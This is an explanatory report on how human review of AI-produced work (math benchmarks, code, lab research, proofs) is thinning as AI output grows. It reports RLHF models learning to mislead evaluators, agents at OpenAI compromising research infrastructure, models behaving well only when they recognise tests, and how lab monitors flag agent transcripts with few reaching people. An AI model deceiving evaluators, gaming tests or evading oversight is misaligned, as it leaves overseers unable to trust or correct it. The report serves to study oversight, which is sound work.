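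A similar audit in mathematics gives a rare hint of how many expert errors human review catches. FrontierMath is a collection of problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. In May 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original set. Earlier human checks had flagged only about one problem in 20, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog and so a weaker source. If that is right, those checks had caught perhaps an eighth of the problems that needed attention. The comparison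 is loose because the two reviews may have applied different standards, but a *d* of one-eighth would be far below the 60% in the table above.

### Training on approval

Reviewers' mistakes can also affect how the next AI behaves. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters cannot tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, the training rewards persuasion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) concludes from experiments with question answering and programming that models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

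The researchers also trained a model with a perfect reward, based only on whether its answers were correct or its programs passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the training had not rewarded good explanations, so the model's explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to choose "unsure".

Both results make useful review harder. Training on approval can lower *d*, because wrong answers become more convincing. Training on correctness alone raises *a*, which raises the ratio a reviewer must reach, while people still doubt many of the right answers. Developers could instead reward models for giving correct answers with explanations people can check, which might make reviewers better at telling right from wrong. The models in these experiments were much weaker than those of 2026, so the size of the effect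 may have changed, but the mechanism requires only that raters make predictable mistakes.

### What a disagreement rate measures

A disagreement rate can be read as an AI error rate when nobody seriously doubts the human answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

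On hard questions, the disagreement rate alone is not enough to tell who is wrong. In the worked case, the AI was right 90% of the time and the expert 70%, and they disagreed on 34% of questions. The rate would be the same if their accuracies were swapped. So a hospital or software company that reports only how often its staff override an AI has not shown whether the overrides help.

*Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Vision on Brazil's National Undergraduate Computer Science Exam* (2024), a small study, illustrates both possibilities. Researchers asked the model to reconsider answers that differed from the official key, then gave three experts the six questions on which it still disagreed. On three questions, the experts unanimously backed the key, so the AI was wrong. On the other three, the experts disagreed with one another. For one of those, the official answer was E and the model chose D, while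 one expert chose A, another chose E and the third considered the question invalid. The exam's organisers had already excluded two of the three disputed questions from the final score.

When experts and an AI disagree, comparing the experts with each other helps to show which side is wrong. If errors are independent, two experts who are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions, while two who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82%. High agreement among experts who answer separately therefore suggests that the AI is wrong when it disagrees with them. But experts who learned from the same textbooks can make the same mistake, so their agreement is not proof.

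A fairer audit also includes cases in which nobody disagreed. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test of 380 multiple-choice questions, experts re-examined the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models answered correctly and 20 that every model answered correctly. If the auditors find many more faults in the hard group, the models' failures are a useful sign of bad questions, but if they find as many in the easy group, they may be finding fault with whatever they examine. The auditors came from the institutions that wrote the test, and some may have known who wrote which question. Outsiders who did not know which answer came from the AI would provide stronger evidence.

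The best evidence comes from sources that don't depend on opinion, such as a laboratory experiment, a machine check or the eventual outcome. When these take too long, an organisation can mix outputs known to be right or wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work and measure *d* and *f* directly. The planted errors have to resemble the ones the AI makes, or the reviewers will look better than they are.

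The number of correct outputs in such a test has to grow with the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors can reject only about 0.6% of correct outputs before wrong rejections outnumber the errors caught. To show at the usual 95% confidence that a reviewer stays within this limit, the reviewer would have to examine about 500 correct outputs without rejecting any. At 99.9% accuracy, the number is about 5,000. If each review took an hour, as the comparisons in *GDPval* did, testing one reviewer would take well over two years of full-time work.

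## Code review in companies and open-source projects

Software teams keep unusually good records of human review. Their tools log who proposed each change, who reviewed it, what they wrote and how long it took, so researchers can track output and review month by month. The logs are less useful for judging reviewers' competence, because they record that someone approved a change but not whether that person would have noticed a serious fault.

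A programmer saves work in small steps called commits and bundles related commits into a pull request. Automated services then usually compile the program and run its tests. After colleagues review the change, someone merges it into the main version of the program, which the team periodically packages as a release for users. This informal review has largely replaced the formal inspections of earlier decades, in which a group worked through the code at a set pace. Some projects require a second person to approve each change before it is merged, while others let authors merge their own work. Reviewers can usually approve a change by clicking a button, without writing anything.

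### A company told to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools, so conditions were close to ideal for large gains.

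The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with other developers' output in the same months, and estimated that AI use had raised output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, so they could not tell how much of it was due to AI. Engineers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

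Review changed a great deal over the same period:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

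The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. The share of reviews with comments fell for human-written code as well as AI-written code. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments.

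These figures allow a rough test of the crossover formula. If each reviewer keeps writing the same number of commented reviews, their total grows by a factor of 1.5 while pull requests grow by a factor of 3.1. The share of pull requests with a human comment should then fall from 39% to 39% × 1.5 / 3.1, or about 19%. The observed figure was 21%. The match may be partly luck, because the figure of three reviews is a median and a few very active reviewers do much of the reviewing. These growth factors also imply that pull requests doubled about every 8 months and reviewers about every 23, fairly close to the earlier hypothetical case, in which output doubled every 6 months and expert hours every 24.

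Overall waiting times give a misleading impression of recovery. The company's 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. Among changes that received a human comment, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes merged without waiting for human review. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

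Review at the company seems to have been limited more by incentives than by how much code its programmers could review. A programmer can manage more than three commented reviews a month, and the company was willing to spend money. By April 2026, it was paying $856 per active developer per month for one AI coding tool. But its target counted merged changes, and programmers did not raise their own count by carefully reading a colleague's code. A company that rewarded reviewing could probably have kept coverage higher, though it would have merged fewer changes.

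### What flat reverts can show

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change broke something. As human review declined at this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

This is decent evidence that a company that stops reading most of its code won't soon have to revert much of it. If AI-written changes had broken the product within days at several times the old rate, reverts would surely have risen.

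In the earlier illustration, 4% of outputs were faulty and a substantive review caught 60% of the faults it covered. A fall in coverage from 39% to 21% would then raise the share of changes that go out faulty from 3.1% to 3.5%, an increase of about a seventh. Only some faults lead to a revert, so an effect this small would be easy to miss even if human review was effective. The automated reviewers may also have caught some of the faults that people no longer looked for.

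Teams can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The increase could be a good sign, if AI made it easy to clear a backlog of old faults, or a bad one, if the fixes were repairing new AI-written code. The researchers could not tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times as well, and their share stayed flat only because everything else grew faster.

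Finally, developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault. People notice a crash on the front page within minutes, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years. When code has become hard to maintain, there is no single change that someone would want to revert. He et al. therefore claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about open-source projects. Bug-fixing commits rose 13% immediately after projects adopted AI, but the increase was not statistically significant, and there was no sign of a broad decline in quality. However, average activity fell from 19.2 to 7.7 commits a month after adoption, so these projects are a poor test of what happens when reviewers have far more code to review.

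### Coverage and depth in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks. By this measure, about 80% of changes with no detectable trace of AI received a human review throughout. The rate for changes with such a trace was typically about 8 percentage points lower. These traces appeared in 17% of pull requests by the end, which is a minimum because many tools leave none.

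Review depth, measured in comments per thousand lines reviewed, fell sharply from about 4 in early 2024. By June 2026 it was about 1.8 for changes without a trace of AI (46% of the earlier level) and 1.4 for changes with one (36%). Over the same period, the median regular contributor's submissions rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. Multiplying the two trends suggests that reviewers wrote slightly more comments per contributor than before, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. Similarly, the number of reviews with comments at the company stayed level as the volume grew.

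The drop in comments per line probably exaggerates how much less closely reviewers are reading. Reviewers tend to comment on ideas, and wordier code takes more lines to express the same idea. Bodkin and colleagues also counted lines in automatically generated files. Still, a reviewer who makes the same number of comments on three times as much code is unlikely to be examining it as closely.

The 80% figure excludes 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% in the worst later months, although the later rate was nearer 40% in projects that were active throughout. Fleet accounts supplied 4.7% of merged changes in early 2024 and 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. With these accounts included, the monthly figures imply that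 overall review coverage fell from about 77% in March 2024 to 72% in March 2026. Overall coverage can therefore fall even when the review rate for ordinary contributors stays the same, because automated accounts make up more of the total.

Open-source projects can also protect their reviewers by merging a smaller share of submissions. In the projects Bodkin and colleagues studied, submissions nearly quadrupled, from about 72,000 a quarter to 285,000, while merged changes tripled. The share merged within eight weeks fell from 75% to 57%. This comparison is loose because the set of active projects also grew, and some of the unmerged submissions may have been bad. But it fits Naito's prediction that an institution that maintains the quality of its review will have to accept a smaller fraction of submissions. The employer in He and colleagues' study wanted its engineers' changes merged and accepted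 weaker review instead.

### Why the studies disagree

A third study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found human review increasing. It followed pull requests written by AI agents in public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Among those that were merged, the share with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for changes written by people. Two of the researchers also worked on the company study, so the conflicting results do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

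Part of the explanation is who counts as a reviewer. A developer who asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it could be seen as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author approving their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the person who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for the equivalent pattern in human-written ones. Agent-written changes therefore get more independent review than human-written ones if that person counts as independent, and less if not.

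A developer who asks an AI for a code change and then reads it counts as a human reviewer, but this is a weaker check than review by a second person. The developer may share any mistaken assumptions behind the change, and wants the task finished.

The studies also measure different things. A one-click review raises coverage as much as an hour of reading does. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Yu and others in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they grew used to agents. Coverage could still rise under those conditions, for example if a project required someone to approve every change an agent made and its reviewers gradually stopped reading the changes.

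Pooling projects can also make it look as if agents' work in particular is neglected. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects and found that 61% had received no review, human or automated. But in the projects where they could compare agents with people, 29% of agent-written changes went unreviewed, versus 35% of human-written ones. The high overall figure came mostly from projects outside that comparison.

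Duma and colleagues' data imply that a person took part in reviewing 30% of agent-written changes and 31% of human-written ones in the shared projects, and 16% of agent-written changes across all projects. The human comments differed more between the two groups. Ordinary review remarks, a broad category that includes brief ones such as "thanks", made up 94% of human comments on human-written changes and 66% on agent-written changes. Another 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent.

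| Study | Setting | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | One company | Any human review | 89% to 68% |
| He and colleagues | One company | Human-written comment | about 39% to 21% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | AI projects, ordinary changes without AI traces | Formal review by a person other than the author | about 80% throughout |
| Bodkin and colleagues | AI projects, excluding fleet accounts | Human comment on specific lines | 20–26% in the later period |
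| Agarwal and colleagues | Public projects, merged agent-written changes | Any human review | under 50% to about 86% |
| Duma and colleagues | Popular public projects, agent-written changes | Any human review | 16% overall, 30% in shared projects |

The two measures based on comments are the closest to the human-checked share. About a fifth to a quarter of changes received a written human comment, both at the company and in the AI projects. That puts this kind of software between the two thresholds, but the first crossing can't be attributed to AI, because the company's share was only about 48% of merged changes even in its best month before the mandate. The true human-checked share may be higher, because careful readers do not always comment.

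Agarwal and colleagues doubted that more counting would explain why these trends differ. With the help of language models, they sorted the opinions in 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions, and used them to build a theory of how agents affect review. Its central claim is that AI can make review better or worse depending on the team's expertise and how it organises the work. The theory is based on what programmers believe and nobody has tested it yet, but it would explain why a company and a volunteer project moved in opposite directions.

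### How much of the extra code reaches users

Code that nobody ships needs little review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated how AI tools changed the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at each stage from writing to release. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people using AI privately. The table adds up their estimates for successive generations of tools.

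| Stage | Increase from autocomplete and interactive agents | Increase with autonomous agents added |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 970% | 1,630% |
| Commits | 145% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 77% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 39% | 53% |
| Releases | 30% | not estimated |

Excluding autonomous agents, commits rose 145%, far more than the 30% increase in releases. The headline comparison slightly overstates this gap because its 180% increase in commits includes autonomous agents, while the releases figure does not.

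Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks, including review. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value below 1 means that the two mostly have to grow together, so more code achieves little unless people also put more effort into the later stages.

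This is consistent with review slowing software development, but other steps could also explain it. Much of the shrinkage occurs between lines of code and commits, before any reviewer sees the work, and some of that may reflect wordy AI code. After review, someone still has to decide what to ship and when, so a team that releases on the first of every month won't release more often by reviewing faster.

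Forecasts depend heavily on the stage at which output is measured. Reviewers' work appears to have grown about 17 times per developer when measured in lines of code, but only 2.5 times when measured in pull requests. Pull requests are the better measure of how many decisions reviewers face, though each one may take longer than before. Much of the extra software may also have few users, in which case the faults reviewers miss would do less harm. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in major app stores since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new applications in their first three months.

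### A rewrite too large to read

The largest AI-written changes are too large to review line by line on any normal schedule. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a popular tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he wanted to eliminate a class of memory errors that Rust's compiler can detect. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release Anthropic model for much of the job.

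The original program had about 535,000 lines. An older guideline for formal inspections puts careful reading at 200 to 400 lines an hour, so reading it all once would take about 1,340 to 2,675 hours, or 8 to 16 months for one full-time reviewer. The port took 11 days, so keeping pace would have required 15 to 30 people reading eight hours a day with no days off. The change that Sumner finally merged added just over a million lines, which would nearly double these estimates. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, enough to occupy 195 to 390 readers.

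At an illustrative $100 an hour, having people read all 535,000 lines once would have cost between $134,000 and $268,000, comparable to the AI work, which cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that a port by hand would have taken three engineers a year, so even with full human review the AI port would have needed less labour. But review would have extended the port from 11 days to months, unless Bun could find dozens of qualified readers at once.

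Sumner's own checking focused mostly on the process. Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how patterns in one language should map to the other, and read over the resulting guide. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes some of the guide's rules, which banned several common Rust libraries and required a note wherever the translation had to depart from the original in a particular way. The agents then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

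At least two other agents reviewed the code each agent wrote. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. Sumner monitored the work, read some of the output, and changed the instructions when the same problem kept appearing. For example, when agents began writing long comments to justify clumsy workarounds, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

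The decisive check was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in a third language, so the agents could run the same tests on the old program and the new one. On one test system, it contained more than 60,000 tests making about 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all six supported platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had deleted or skipped any.

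By July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things the port had broken. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For instance, the code inside a Zig assertion always runs, but the compiler removes the similar-looking Rust assertion from the finished product, along with any useful work the code inside it did. A tired human reader comparing the two versions could easily have missed that too.

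Liu (2026), a programmer writing on a personal blog, objected that no human had read all of the new code. Liu argued that passing tests shows that a program behaves correctly in situations somebody thought to test, but not how it handles errors, heavy loads or several operations at once. The objection is correct, but the same was true of the old program, which had a long list of memory bugs despite its human authors. Real use has since provided another check. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's Claude Code program, a sign that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

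The port is therefore good evidence that a team can replace most line-by-line reading when it has a precise standard of correctness. Here the standard was the old program and the tests built up over years. A team building a new product has neither, and must decide what the right behaviour is before a machine can check it. The port also left Bun's engineers with a program that none of them had written. Sumner tried to limit this problem by keeping the new code's structure close to the old, so that engineers who knew the old code could find their way around the new.

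### Vulnerability reports

Software projects also have to review reports of security flaws, and outsiders control how many arrive. Many projects pay outsiders for finding flaws, through programs called bug bounties. With AI, someone can produce a convincing false report in minutes, while a maintainer may need hours to show that the flaw does not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, largely to remove the incentive to send in poor ones, many of them written with AI. If one report in 20 is genuine and each takes two hours to assess, maintainers spend 40 hours for every real flaw they find. They cannot safely ignore the reports, because a genuine one may describe a serious flaw.

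Better AI tools help with false reports but can lengthen the queue of true ones, since someone must confirm each flaw, repair it, review the repair and get the new version to users. Bun's team has automated much of this work. A program feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers (the parts that interpret files) around the clock and passes any failures to an AI agent, which reproduces the fault and proposes a fix. By July the program had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests for people to review. Reviewers can manage that many because a machine has already shown that each fault is real. A volunteer project that received the same 15 findings as written descriptions, mixed with hundreds of false ones, would have far more work to do before it could fix anything.

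## How AI laboratories review their own models' work

Engineers could fix errors in the Rust version of Bun with another change, but errors in AI research can be harder to undo. Some of the code that agents write at AI laboratories prepares training data or grades a model's answers, so a mistake in it can affect the next model. If an agent writes a grading program that gives full marks to certain wrong answers, training rewards the model for those answers, and fixing the grader afterwards doesn't change the model. The laboratory has to retrain it, which is expensive, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to detect the flaw in the first place.

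Agents doing research can also reach wrong conclusions. If an agent reports that a training method works when it doesn't, colleagues who build on it will probably notice eventually. But if it wrongly reports that a good method fails, the laboratory drops the method and has no reason to look at it again.

### What the laboratories publish

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. That figure counts only lines that went into production. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

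The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read the extra lines. An engineer who spent five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would need 40 hours a week to review the same share at the same pace.

Anthropic says that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" and explains this with Amdahl's law. Under this rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one to review. Even if AI cuts the writing time to nothing, each change still takes an hour, so the team can go at most five times as fast. To go any faster, the same people would have to spend less time on review.

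Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition of "leads" requires a person to supervise and approve the work, but not to understand it. According to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages. Claude investigated how staff did each task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The share that Claude led had been below 1% in February. By August, Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, though none of it ran without people.

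OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. A researcher with two hours a day for review would therefore have under five minutes for each hour of agent work. Over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

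Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The two figures are compatible, since an engineer can steer a change that AI writes.

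### What the figures leave out

None of these figures measures whether anyone understood the result. The rate of human intervention comes closest, but it would be zero both for a researcher who read an agent's whole analysis and found nothing wrong and for one who only glanced at the final chart.

Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude less often than they did a year ago. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Another Claude model judges which sessions succeeded, counting only those that needed no corrections. Much of the rise is probably real, because the models improved a great deal over those months. But the measured rate would also rise if staff read less of Claude's output, because they would then make fewer corrections.

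Some signs that automation is going well could also mean that colleagues know less about one another's work. OpenAI says that fewer researchers now come to the sessions where its teams help with faulty experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Agents seem to be solving these problems instead, but the sessions also gave a second person a reason to look at the experiment.

Outsiders have had limited success in filling the gap. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. For METR's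 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk assessors. These evaluators could report how much of the models' work people examine, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published.

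### What staff say about reading the code

Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher and early developer of Lean, warns in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that people are becoming less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of research that models drive. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Selsam adds, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

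Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had not written code by hand in the eight months to June 2026. That alone does not mean Cherny had stopped reading code. But Cherny's guide *Steps of AI Adoption*, published in July, puts Anthropic on a step where people manage only by exception.

Selsam was arguing that AI is dangerous, and Cherny runs a product that automates programming. They have opposite reasons to describe the change, so their agreement makes their accounts somewhat more credible. But both may use AI more heavily than their colleagues. In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The heaviest users probably read a much smaller fraction of what their agents write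 than typical users do.

### From reading every change to supervising by exception

The table combines Anthropic's history of its own work with Cherny's guide. Its last two rows are steps 3 and 4 of the guide, and Cherny describes Anthropic as "on step 3 and pushing toward 4".

| Stage | What AI does | What people read | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted writing | Suggests short pieces of code | Every line | What to build, how to build it, and whether each line is right |
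| Delegated changes | Writes whole changes | Each change before it merges | The goal, the design, and whether to merge |
| Supervision by exception | Writes and reviews changes | Cases that automatic checks flag | The goal, what agents have to work with, and what counts as an exception |
| Closed loop | Starts most of the other agents | Flagged cases | The overall aim, and when to stop |

People still make most decisions about what to work on. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what its agents write.

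Anthropic tested whether Claude could make smaller research decisions. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Human judgment therefore still adds something, but researchers who review only exceptions have fewer chances to use it.

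In Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, few cases reach a person. According to IT之家, one automatic system blocked about one action in 47,000 in August 2026. Another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If each transcript took ten minutes to read, reviewing all the flagged ones would take more than 400 people working full time.

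These systems look for dangerous behaviour. They may not flag an agent that follows its instructions but reaches a wrong conclusion, so a laboratory would need other checks to catch bad research.

People can also stop the work, as OpenAI did on 20 July 2026 after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted where its Astra model could run. Computing for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model to give reviewers time to catch up may therefore leave them with almost as much to review as before.

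### Checking results without reading the code

A laboratory may not need to read the code if it measures the results. Selsam, despite the warnings in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, calls AI research largely a well-defined game of improving a few carefully chosen measures, and says most such improvements do make models more powerful. Researchers can track training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts its training data, score the model on benchmarks, and rerun the experiment. They already depend on measurements like these because nobody can work out how a trained model will behave by reading its billions of numbers.

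Reviewing a model's work by measuring its results works well when the measure is close to the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. If the correctness checks are thorough, reviewers can tell whether the new program is better by timing it, even if nobody understands how it works.

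In another case, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That drop is better evidence that the fixes worked than reviewers' approval of each fix would be, provided that Claude did not turn off the error reports.

Rerunning experiments guards well against lucky results. Suppose agents try 1,000 ideas, of which 20 really work. A test that detects 80% of the good ideas and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones will pass 16 good ideas and 49 bad ones, so three-quarters of the apparent successes are false. Repeating the test on those 65, with fresh random choices and fresh questions, leaves about 13 good ideas and 2 or 3 bad ones. Agents can do this without a human reader. Rerunning becomes more important as researchers run more experiments, and at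 OpenAI the number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026.

### When a score rises for the wrong reason

Rerunning an experiment does not reveal a mistake that affects every run. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to improve the filter that selects web pages for training. The new model's score on a 2,000-question benchmark rises from 60% to 66%, far more than luck would explain. But the filter favours pages that resemble exam material, and some of those pages contain 300 of the benchmark's questions with their answers. The model now gets all 300 right instead of 180, and does no better on the other 1,700.

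The usual checks would all show good results. Training loss might fall, because exam pages repeat one another and are easy to predict. A second agent that reran the experiment would train on the same pages and get 66% again. Supervision by exception would probably miss the problem, since a six-point gain looks like a success. If the laboratory adopted the filter, it would overestimate its next model and judge later experiments against an inflated baseline.

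Reading the code might not reveal the mistake either, because the filter does what the agent said it would. Someone has to ask where the gain came from. They could find out quickly by comparing scores on benchmark questions that appear in the training pages with scores on those that don't, or by testing the model on new, unpublished questions. A laboratory can require such a test for every change to its training data, but first someone has to think of the ways a score could mislead. So outcome checks can replace much of the reading, but people still need to understand the experiment well enough to choose a measurement that would expose a wrong explanation.

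Even a genuine gain on small models may not carry over to larger ones. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. Only a test on larger models could have shown this, and such tests cost more, so a laboratory can't run them for every promising idea.

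Outcome checks are least reliable for testing whether a model behaves well. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, Selsam argues that models are becoming so good at recognising tests that they will behave well in them, however they would behave elsewhere. Scores for alignment, meaning how well a model's aims match what people intend, would then rise like any other benchmark. If Selsam is right, an agent could change the safety training in a way that improved every score but left the next model no safer, and repeating the tests would not reveal the problem. Laboratories therefore have more reason to keep human review of the data and grading code used in safety training than of code that makes a program run faster.

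## Mathematical proofs

A valid proof settles its theorem for good, whereas a benchmark score can rise for the wrong reason. Proof checkers such as Lean can verify proofs automatically. During 2026, machines took over much of the checking in mathematics, and mathematicians began to debate what purpose it served to read proofs themselves.

### How mathematicians accept a proof

A mathematician with a new proof usually posts it online and submits it to a journal, whose editor asks one or more specialists to referee it. The referees judge whether the argument is right and whether the result is new and interesting enough to publish. Refereeing commonly takes several months to more than a year. Referees rarely check every line. They look hardest at the steps where that kind of argument is likely to fail, and mostly trust the author with the routine parts.

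That trust depends on the norm that authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which contains recommendations from an advisory group of mathematicians, sets out this norm. Mathematicians who write important papers also give talks and answer colleagues' questions, so checking continues long after the referees have finished.

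Often only a handful of people can referee a paper, and a long proof can exhaust them. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, the first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. A computer verified it in November 2026.

Referees were unable to fully check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales announced his proof in 1998, and it combined about 250 pages of text with about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees, who reported after four years that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify it, because they had no energy left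 to check the computer calculations. The journal still published it in 2005.

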